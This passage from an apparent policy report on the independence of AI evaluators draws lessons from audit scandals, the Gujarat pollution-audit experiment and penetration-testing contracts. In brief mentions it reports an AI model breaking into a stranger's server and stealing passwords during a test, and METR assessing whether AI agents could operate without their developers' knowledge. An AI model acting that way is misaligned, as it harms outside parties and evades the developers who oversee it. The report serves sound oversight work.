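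Suppose, as another invented example, that reporting a failure loses the firm one client, while being caught hiding it loses the firm every client. Hiding the failure is then more profitable only if the chance of being caught is below that one client's share of the firm's profits. With 100 equal clients, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the firm has almost no reason to hide the failure. With four equal clients, it is 25 per cent. If the client at risk provides 60 per cent of the profits, it is 60 per cent.

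So the number of clients matters less than how evenly the profits are spread among them. An AI evaluator that depends on a few large developers is much closer to the firm with four clients than to the firm with 100, however many small customers it also has. The dependence that counts may also be an individual's or an office's rather than the whole firm's. Arthur Andersen had clients all over the world, but Enron's fees mattered far more to the partners who handled its account than to the rest of the firm.

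Exposure must also make clients leave, which may not happen in a field with few competent evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working with Irregular after the 2026 incidents. If exposure costs the firm only half its profits, the thresholds double, to 2 per cent for the firm with 100 clients and 50 per cent for the firm with four.

DeAngelo's argument is strongest when clients want an auditor that outsiders trust. But some clients want a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency may then attract business. This happened in the market for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers later tested what happened when factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

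### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent a report to the state regulator. The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. No audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

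Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 factories subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

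- **Random assignment:** the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- **Payment from a central pool:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from the study's funds, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- **Re-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges never audited factories of this type themselves.
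- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only:** the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to re-check a sample of factories under the old rules. The auditors there had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The false reporting was especially clear for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the limit, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with only 19 per cent of the re-check readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose that range, because the reading passes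 without looking suspiciously low.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Some misreporting continued. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, while the re-checks found 14 per cent there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing a payment scheme, because it means the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

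The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The reduction was mainly in water pollution at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator often sent closure notices to factories at more than ten times the limit, or cut off their power, but rarely did either to those just over it. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit.

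The experiment introduced the new rules as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. So it can't show that payment from a central pool alone would have made auditors honest, or that re-checks would have worked while factories still chose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. A factory that picks its own auditor can look for a lenient one even if a pool pays the bill. An auditor with higher pay and no re-checks could keep the extra money without reporting more honestly.

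There are some clues about what each part of the new rules contributed. Auditors under these rules already reported higher pollution in the first year, before they were paid for accuracy, so some of the improvement did not depend on that pay. Reported pollution then jumped when the pay began, which suggests that it helped, but everyone under the new rules began receiving it at the same time, so another change could have contributed to the jump. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, presumably because they thought they might be re-checked there too.

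Pay made little difference in the laboratory study by Moore and colleagues. Those results appear to conflict with the Gujarat study, probably because the two studies dealt with different behaviour. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking one knows the reading is made up and can stop, but an auditor who approves a client's ambiguous accounting may sincerely believe it is acceptable. AI evaluation involves both kinds of work. A re-check could show whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether the results hold up, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a strange log entry should be called an incident.

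An AI version of the scheme would face other difficulties. The Gujarat colleges could measure the same chimney again, but rerunning an AI test requires the same version of the model, which only the developer can provide. Random assignment would also require enough competent organisations to choose from. Evaluators may need months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must invest in knowing the client.

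### Ways to pay for AI evaluations

Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions about the field's independence remained open. These evaluators are funded in quite different ways, but in each case a developer or funder can take something away from them.

| Arrangement | Who usually chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator can still lose |
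|---|---|---|
| Payment by the client | The client | The next contract, and access |
| Payment from a pool | The fund, a regulator or the client, depending on the rules | Its place in the scheme, and access |
| Public funding | A government | Its budget, and access where no law guarantees it |
| Donations, with no fee | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | Access, free use of models, and donors' support |

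Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends payment by the client. The firm generally asks for a fair market fee because it thinks evaluation should develop as larger industries have, at least until better mechanisms exist. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not work on its evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious temptations except the hope of a renewed contract, and a firm with adequate income can afford enough skilled people to do the job.

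The conflict becomes worse when the evaluator also sells the client something else. Scale AI, for example, has supplied training data to developers whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of such rankings, illustrates how this could bias results even if everyone acts in good faith. It describes a simulation in which two AI models stood in for the expert staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers used each set of answers to train a separate model. Both simulated companies then judged the trained models on 805 new questions. The company played by Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61 per cent of the time, while its rival preferred that model only 49 per cent of the time. Human experts might behave differently, and the test covered only one pair of companies. But the simulation involved no financial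 motive or advance access to the test questions, so the bias came from the same idea of a good answer shaping both the training data and the judging.

Pooled funding would separate the evaluator's fee from the individual client. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund paid for by the leading developers, arguing that donations are too small and unpredictable. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could help start the fund. The evidence from Gujarat only partly supports pooling, because the researchers there also stopped factories from choosing their auditors and had a fifth of the readings re-checked. A fund that let each developer pick its own evaluator would leave much of the incentive to write mild reports. So would a fund whose board answered to the developers as a group, since they all have some interest in such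 reports.

A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on commercial fees, and government bodies can handle classified information that private firms may not see. Taxpayers bear the costs, and a government institute also needs developers' goodwill where the law does not require them to cooperate. Failures are still embarrassing for a publicly funded evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute, which had no clients to retain, still had a reputation to protect when it had a testing incident in 2026.

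METR is the best-known example of an evaluator that charges developers nothing. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also makes significant use of free access to developers' models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once listed both this access and METR's openness to donations from developers' employees among the organisation's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies.

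METR refused fees but still cares what developers think of it, and it has been unusually frank about this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn partway through without METR disclosing it. They could also remove confidential information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions.

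METR stands by its conclusions, but it said that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these terms and smaller decisions, such as how hard to contest a removal. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any careful author drops weak claims, but when an evaluator needs the company's goodwill, Moore's experiments give reason to doubt that it can tell how much the relationship has influenced its judgment of which claims are weak.

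Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared building with some of them. The argument about authority applies to any evaluator that depends on voluntary access, whoever pays it. It is a stronger reason to want legal rights of access than to prefer paid evaluators to METR, since paid evaluators can lose their fee as well as their access.

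Donors can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that the AEF-1 standard for independent evaluations lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it doesn't address how companies could use future access to put pressure on evaluators. He also found that one person credited in METR's risk report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies assessed. This was not in the report's AEF-1 checklist, which covers only current employment.

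### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test made up of unpublished problems in advanced mathematics. The next month OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. According to a post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

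Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI planned to hold back. The contract prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Even then, Epoch AI did not mention who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. These facts became public after a contractor complained online, and Fortune (2025) reported an apology from Epoch AI's associate director.

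Readers took o3's score as an outside check without knowing that the company being tested owned the test, though none of this shows that the score was wrong. The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI stayed silent, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

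### Questions to ask before hiring an evaluator

An evaluator has an interest in how it answers, so it helps to ask for contracts, names and dates that can be checked.

1. What share of your income comes from us, and what share from your largest client? A firm that gets a quarter of its income from one developer has much more reason to protect that developer than a firm that gets 1 per cent.
2. Do you sell anything else to the companies you evaluate, such as training data or consulting, and have any of them invested in you?
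3. Does any payment depend on what you find? Ask about bonuses and promised follow-on work as well as the main fee.
4. Which developers give you free use of their models outside a specific evaluation, and how quickly could they withdraw it?
5. Who on the team has worked for us or a competitor in the past four years, advised either of us, or discussed a job? Include close family members, and ask about investments too.
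6. Who are your main donors, and do they hold shares in AI companies?
7. Does any agreement prevent you from naming a funder or saying who owns the test and can see the answers?
8. Can a company withdraw from your assessment without readers finding out? If it removes material from the report, will you mark every removal?
9. Who decides whether an odd event counts as an incident, and does that person also look after the client's account? Ask to see some events that the firm examined and dismissed, with the reasons.
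10. Who else keeps the logs? If the evaluator has the only copy, nobody outside it can easily discover a failure.
11. Has an outside organisation ever repeated a sample of your tests, and may we see the results that did not match?
12. When did you last tell a client about a mistake of yours that the client had not noticed? Ask for the notice itself, with names removed if necessary, and compare its date with the date on which the firm found the mistake.

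## What auditors did when their own audits had failed

Financial auditors have faced doubts about their own work for longer than any other kind of evaluator. In four large collapses, the auditor gave the public no warning until somebody else had exposed the problem. These cases are notorious, and an auditor that promptly corrects a mistake seldom ends up in court, so they show how silence and delay happen but not how often.

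| Company and auditor | Last clean opinion | Who exposed the problem | What the auditor had disclosed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (Arthur Andersen) | February 2001 | An employee, journalists and the US securities regulator | Nothing in public |
| Carillion (KPMG) | March 2017 | The company itself, four months later | Nothing in public |
| Wirecard (EY) | April 2019 | Journalists, then a special audit by KPMG | Private warnings to the company in 2017 |
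| NMC Health (EY) | On the 2018 accounts | Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting against the shares | Nothing in public |

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the 2000 audit and $27 million for other work that year. A committee of Enron's directors, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that Andersen had also billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and Chewco, partnerships that helped Enron keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen then audited the accounting it had advised on, which created a self-review threat.

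Andersen's senior partners knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 they met to discuss whether to keep it. They talked about Enron's aggressive deals and the conflict of interest of its finance chief, who also ran the LJM partnerships. An internal email about the meeting, which a congressional committee later released, mentioned that Andersen's fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. The partners kept the client, and Andersen approved the 2000 accounts that month.

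The US Supreme Court's 2005 judgment in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* describes what Andersen, Enron's auditor, did as the company's accounting problems emerged. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a senior accountant at Enron, warned the company's chairman and two Andersen partners of looming accounting scandals. Andersen formed a crisis team in early September. On October 9 one of its lawyers noted that an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was "highly probable". On October 10 a partner told staff at a training session that if they destroyed documents under the firm's normal policy and a lawsuit arrived the next day, that would be fine.

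Over the following weeks, the lawyer and the lead audit partner reminded the Enron team to follow the document policy. The team shredded paper and deleted files in large quantities, and stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. The policy told staff to keep everything if someone threatened litigation, so a reminder to follow it could sound entirely proper, and nobody had to order staff to hide evidence.

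Andersen made some disclosures, but they came late. Enron announced on November 8 that it was restating (correcting and reissuing) its accounts back to 1997, and that nobody should rely on Andersen's opinions for those years. In December Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had made an error of judgement about one partnership and that Enron had withheld information about another. In January 2002 Andersen itself announced that its staff had destroyed documents. By then the SEC had demanded its files, so Andersen could hardly have hidden the loss for long.

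A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of corruptly persuading its staff to destroy documents. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction three years later because the trial judge had misstated the law to the jury. Her instructions allowed jurors to convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and without connecting the shredding to any particular official proceeding. The Court did not find that the shredding had never happened or that it was proper. By the time of the reversal, Andersen had lost most of its clients, and it had stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002.

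Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that had not yet begun. The SEC also began requiring auditors to keep their working papers for seven years.

### KPMG and Carillion

Carillion was a British construction and services company with large public contracts. KPMG approved its 2016 accounts on March 1, 2017. In July and September, Carillion announced expected losses and other provisions of £1.045 billion, and it went into liquidation in January 2018.

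After KPMG gave Carillion a clean audit opinion, and before the company went into liquidation, KPMG staff deceived the inspectors who were checking the audit. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, regularly inspects a selection of audit files. The Fountain Court Chambers barristers who presented the FRC's case explain that, during the inspection, KPMG staff wrote minutes for meetings held months earlier with overseas auditors and presented them as records made at the time. They did the same with a spreadsheet that supposedly showed how they had chosen which construction contracts to test. According to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), two of the same people had also misled inspectors about the audit of another company, Regenersis.

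One of the five people sanctioned was a 25-year-old who had not yet qualified as an accountant. He had copied minutes into an old document on his manager's instructions. The disciplinary tribunal found that he had acted without integrity, though not dishonestly, because the request "would have raised questions in anyone's mind" (City AM, *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says*). He received a severe reprimand and no fine. The tribunal excluded the other four from the profession's institute for seven to ten years.

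KPMG itself reported the deception to the FRC, which then opened its investigation in November 2018 (FRC, 2021). The tribunal believed that the allegations had come to light only because of KPMG's reports. According to the FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022), the tribunal called the firm's response impressive. KPMG had carried out three early reviews after consulting the regulator, and it admitted misconduct before the hearing.

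This is the best example of voluntary disclosure in the four cases, though the timing makes it less remarkable. The FRC had been investigating the Carillion audits since January 2018 and might have noticed on its own that minutes had been written months after the meetings. KPMG could also attribute the deception to a few individuals, whereas admitting that the audits were poor would have called its own methods into question. The firm did admit failings in the audits in settlements that the FRC announced in October 2023, nearly six years after Carillion collapsed.

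Those settlements describe an audit that was not ready to be inspected. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) reports that staff finished some of the 2016 procedures more than six weeks after the date of the signed report, and that KPMG failed to respond to numerous signs that Carillion's core business was losing money. Carillion was a very important client to the firm and to key members of the team, which the FRC called a risk to their objectivity. The FRC made four findings of a lack of objectivity but concluded that most of the breaches were not intentional, deliberate or reckless. That fits the laboratory evidence that people can favour a client without noticing.

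The FRC fined KPMG £21 million for the audits and £14.4 million for misleading the inspectors, and the firm agreed to pay about £9.3 million in costs. For comparison, a 2018 House of Commons inquiry put KPMG's audit fees from Carillion over 19 years at £29 million. KPMG also settled a £1.3 billion claim by Carillion's liquidator (Bloomberg Tax, *UK’s FRC Fines KPMG, Two Former Partners Over Carillion Audit*, 2023).

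The discounts on these fines seem to give auditors little extra reason to report themselves. KPMG's fine for misleading the inspectors was cut by 28 per cent, from £20 million to £14.4 million, for its self-reporting, co-operation and admissions. Its fines for the audits were cut by 30 per cent, although the regulator had opened those investigations. EY received a similar discount in July 2026 over its audit of Made.com, a furniture retailer. The FRC's *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle* (2026) records a 5 per cent reduction for mitigating factors and then 30 per cent for admissions and early settlement, which brought the fine from £1.8 million to £1,197,000.

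Judging only by the published percentages, a firm that co-operates only once the regulator investigates can do as well as one that comes forward. But the cases differ in seriousness, and KPMG might have faced a much larger starting figure if the FRC had discovered the deception itself.

### EY and Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company whose reported profits came largely from business it said partner firms handled in Asia and the Middle East. It said the proceeds, €1.9 billion by the end, were held in trust accounts, but the money almost certainly did not exist.

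EY had audited Wirecard since 2009. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, records that Wirecard hired EY for a second job in September 2016. This was Project Ring, a forensic investigation into claims that Wirecard had overpaid for three companies in India. Wirecard's management board stopped the investigation in 2018. On March 16, 2017, EY told Wirecard that the company had not properly documented some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016, and that EY might have to qualify its opinion, which means stating a reservation in public. EY repeated the warning on March 29 but gave a clean opinion on April 5.

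Investors reading the annual report could not have known about either warning. Two more clean opinions followed, the last on April 24, 2019.

The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In October 2019, after new allegations of false accounting, Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the Asian business. EY, which was then auditing the 2019 accounts, told Wirecard in June that it lacked sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion. EY helped expose the fraud by refusing to approve the accounts, but only after journalists and a rival firm had questioned the same business. According to the BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), a decision of Bavaria's highest court, Wirecard announced on June 22 that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later.

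Investors accuse EY of approving the accounts without asking for original bank statements and balance confirmations for the trust accounts. No court has ruled on that allegation in the investors' joint case. A German parliamentary committee concluded that EY's auditors were guilty of serious failings and said it could not see how they had approved the 2016 accounts.

The official penalties were small for a firm of EY's size. In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found breaches of duty in EY's Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of companies "of public interest", though Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* notes that EY could renew existing contracts. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard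 Audits*. APAS did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. Losing clients probably cost the firm more than the penalties. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reported that Commerzbank, DWS and KfW had left and that EY had won no significant new audits since the scandal.

Wirecard's insolvency administrator had to sue EY to find out what it knew. In December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to open its audit files for 2016 to 2019 and the Project Ring file. EY must also explain in writing why it approved the 2016 accounts after raising objections. Any full explanation will come more than eight years after EY issued its opinion on those accounts.

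The administrator asked too late for the 2014 and 2015 files. The court held that the three-year limit on such requests starts at the latest when the auditor's engagement ends, whether or not the client knows of any misconduct. Under the German rules for counting those years, his right to the 2014 files expired at the end of 2018 and his right to the 2015 files at the end of 2019. The fraud came to light six months later, and the managers who could have asked in time were the people the auditor should have been investigating.

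Investors have had even less success. Germany lets a court settle questions common to many investor lawsuits in one model case, and thousands of Wirecard shareholders hoped to use such a case against EY. The Bavarian court ruled in February 2025 that claims against the auditor did not belong in the model case. It reasoned that EY had addressed its opinions to the company, which then published them, so the opinions were not EY's own statements to the market. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld the decision in October 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not clear EY. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers welcomed it because they can now try to restart individual lawsuits that had been on hold for years.

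### EY and NMC Health

NMC Health ran hospitals from Abu Dhabi and was once worth about £8.6 billion on the London stock exchange. In December 2019 Muddy Waters alleged that it had inflated its profits and hidden debts. The company went into administration, a form of insolvency, in April 2020 after the discovery of billions of pounds of undisclosed debt. Paul (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable* that the court found in November 2026 that NMC's founder, BR Shetty, had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud.

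NMC Health's administrators sued EY's UK firm in London for more than £2 billion over its audits from 2012 to 2018. Their lawyers argued that EY kept auditing NMC despite suspecting that managers were withholding documents about its debts, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health* (2025). In a filing covered by Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY’s NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025), they also quoted a provisional report in which the FRC accused EY of "a complete lack of professional skepticism" in the 2018 audit. Both points come from the administrators' side, and a provisional report can change.

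The trial ran from May to October 2025, but no judgment followed. In May 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* reported that EY had settled for £105.5 million without admitting liability. That is about 5 per cent of the original claim. Bubb Humfryes (2026), in *NMC Health v EY*, infers from the size of the settlement that EY's defence had serious merit. He also points out that the court would have had to decide how sophisticated a fraud must be before an auditor is not to blame for missing it.

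NMC's creditors may receive little of the money. Outside investors had financed the lawsuit, and Bubb Humfryes reports that they got back about £48 million and earned a return of £22 million, which leaves £35.5 million before other costs.

Still, civil claims cost British auditors far more than fines do. This settlement alone was almost six times the £18.2 million in financial sanctions that the FRC reported for all of 2025/26. EY's UK firm had £184 million set aside for legal and regulatory claims in 2025, up from £44 million a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Boosts UK Funds for Fines, Legal Claims as Audit Woes Mount* (2026). A firm facing claims of that size has strong reasons to admit nothing until it has settled them.

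A claimant who proves that an auditor was careless may still recover little, because they must also show that a better audit would have prevented the loss. Hogan Lovells' *Causation, statutory architecture and the limits of auditor liability* discusses an English ruling of March 2026 about a company whose directors had declared £4.5 million in cash when it had £6.50 in the bank. The law firm concludes that substantial damages for an auditor's breach are hard to win when the loss results from the directors' own fraud.

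### Weak controls that nobody reported

Statistical studies can include failures that the press never reported. Since 2004 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required managers of larger US listed companies to report each year on their internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors and fraud. The auditor gives its own opinion on those controls. A serious defect is called a material weakness, and reporting one is meant to warn investors before it produces false accounts.

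Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether companies disclosed control weaknesses in time. They could not observe hidden weaknesses directly, so they studied companies that had later restated their accounts and linked the errors to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed a weakness in their original reports for the misstated years, and that share fell over the study period.

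They also found that a warning was less likely at companies that were larger, needed to raise outside capital, paid their auditor more for non-audit services or used one of the largest audit firms. It was more likely when the auditor had put in more effort, the company was in financial distress or had reported problems before, or the auditor or management had recently changed.

The result for large audit firms is hard to reconcile with the theory that they are more honest because they have more reputation to lose. It does not refute the theory, because Rice and Weber studied only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. Large firms may catch the obvious weaknesses early and get clients to fix them, in which case the weaknesses that later cause restatements would be the hardest to see. The fee result is also hard to interpret, because companies that buy a lot of consulting tend to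 be complicated, which makes their defects easier to miss. The study controls for several such differences but cannot remove all of them.

The study also can't show whether an auditor overlooked a weakness or noticed it and played it down. A company that has just restated its accounts may describe its old controls more harshly than a fair observer would have at the time. The study is still good evidence that a clean report often came before an admitted failure, but it is weaker evidence about the auditors' motives.

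### Restatements after a new partner takes over

If auditors have trouble seeing or admitting their own mistakes, old errors should surface when somebody new takes charge. US law makes this testable by requiring the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years. The audit firm, its methods and most of its financial interest in the client stay the same.

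For years US audit reports did not name the audit partner. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) identified partners from letters between companies and the SEC, some of which listed the partner by name as a copied recipient. A different name in a later letter showed that the partner had changed. The study compared companies that changed partner with others that did not.

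New errors were no less common after a new partner took over an audit, but companies discovered more errors in earlier accounts and announced more restatements. They also made larger allowances for tax benefits that they might never use, which suggests that the new partners were more sceptical of managers' forecasts.

Most of these handovers happened because the partner had reached the five-year limit. This makes the evidence more persuasive than a study of companies that change audit firms, which they often do because they are already in a dispute. But some partners retire early or leave a troubled client, and companies that exchange letters with the SEC are under scrutiny that can itself expose errors. Comparing them with other companies that received letters reduces the second problem but does not remove it if the SEC was pressing one group harder.

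New partners may prompt more restatements because they have to learn the accounts from the beginning and will ask about matters their predecessors regarded as settled. They can also report an old error without admitting one of their own. The higher number of restatements therefore doesn't show that the earlier partners had hidden anything. Both explanations support having someone who did not do the original work review a suspected failure, but only the second implies that the original auditor had a reason to keep quiet.

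### The duty to escalate illegal acts

US law does require auditors to report some problems to the government. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when an auditor of a listed company comes across information suggesting an illegal act. The duty has several stages:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts.
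2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken proper corrective action, and this failure would justify changing the audit opinion or resigning, the auditor reports to the full board.
4. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of its notice.
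5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one further business day to give the SEC its report. Resigning does not remove this duty.

An investor or client cannot sue the auditor over what it says in such a report, and the SEC can penalise an auditor that wilfully fails to make one.

Very few cases reach the SEC. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 29 reports under Section 10A between 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. In a separate study, it found that 845 companies had announced restatements between January 1997 and June 2002, a period that included the Enron scandal. The gap between the two figures is wide, although most restatements involve honest errors that auditors wouldn't have needed to report.

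These reports are rare partly because of how the law works. A company can stop the process at the third stage by correcting the problem, and the threat of a report may persuade it to do so. An auditor must also make several judgements before it has to go outside the company, and at any of them it can decide that the evidence is insufficient. Berardino told Congress that Andersen had notified Enron's audit committee of "possible illegal acts" in November 2001. By then the SEC was already investigating.

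Section 10A covers the client's conduct, so an auditor that realises its own work was poor has no matching duty under that section to tell the SEC. A separate US auditing standard covers facts that existed when the auditor signed its opinion but came to light later. If those facts would have changed the opinion and people are still relying on it, the auditor must ask the client to correct the record. If the client refuses, the auditor must tell regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the opinion that it is no longer reliable. An auditor can therefore have a duty to withdraw a wrong opinion without having to say publicly that it should have caught the error.

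### What carries over to AI evaluation

The most useful lesson for a client of an AI evaluator is to keep its own copy of the test records. The KPMG staff could pass off new minutes as old ones, and the Andersen team could shred papers, because their firms controlled the files. An AI test produces logs automatically, so a client that receives them as the test runs can check any later version against its copy. This protection is cheaper and stronger than anything available to the FRC's inspectors. The German ruling on Wirecard's older files also shows why the contract should state how long the client may ask for records, counting from when it discovers a problem.

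EY's letters to Wirecard in March 2017 contained the information that investors needed, but the opinion it published three weeks later did not. An AI evaluator can likewise raise a serious concern in a draft and drop it from the final report after talking to the developer, though it may have good reasons, such as new evidence. A regulator or client can ask the evaluator to list every concern from its drafts and note how it resolved each one. The Bundesgerichtshof ordered EY to provide essentially this for 2016.

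The partner study suggests having someone new re-examine earlier work at fixed intervals, before anyone suspects a fault. A large audit firm can do this easily. An AI evaluator with 50 employees may have only two or three people who understand a given test, so the client might need to bring in an outside reviewer.

Other parts of the audit record apply poorly to AI evaluators. The FRC could find that KPMG had not gathered sufficient evidence because binding standards require auditors to gather it. AI evaluators have no comparable rules, so one that missed a dangerous capability can often argue that its tests were reasonable for the time and money available. They also have no routine inspectors, although some proposals for AI oversight copy the audit model. Investors have had difficulty suing auditors, and they usually have no clear claim against an evaluator whose report they did not rely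 on when buying shares.

In all four cases the client also collapsed. An administrator or liquidator replaced the managers, had no future business with the auditor to protect, and had strong reason to look for someone to sue. A developer whose evaluator misses a fault will usually stay in business under the same managers, who may prefer not to revisit the evaluation. Without a bankruptcy, the evaluator's files might never become public.

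Auditors also rarely cause the harm themselves. Wirecard's managers reported money that didn't exist, and EY failed to notice. When an AI model breaks into a stranger's server during a test, the evaluator's own work is part of the cause. That makes legal responsibility easier to trace than in an audit claim, where the parties can argue for years about what a better audit would have prevented. Time also matters more. Wirecard's administrator waited five years for a ruling on EY's files, but a company whose passwords an AI model has just stolen needs to change them that day.

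## Contract terms for incidents, drawn from penetration testing

Penetration testers attack systems that people are using, so their contracts have to allow for the chance that the test does harm. The two sides can agree more easily on who can stop the test, who gets the first phone call and who pays for the damage if they do so in advance, when neither knows which terms will favor it.

Two guides set out the usual terms: the NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015, clarified in 2017), written for businesses that handle payment cards. Both are advice, and a contract can depart from them.

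### What the parties agree before a test

The rules of engagement list the systems that the tester may attack and those it must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client can't do without for a day. Scarfone and colleagues want the rules to state forbidden actions unambiguously. They also advise testers to check public registration records before attacking any internet address on the client's list, because one wrong digit could direct the attack at a stranger's system. The leader of the test team and the client's senior managers sign the rules. Testers who enter buildings carry a signed form to show the police.

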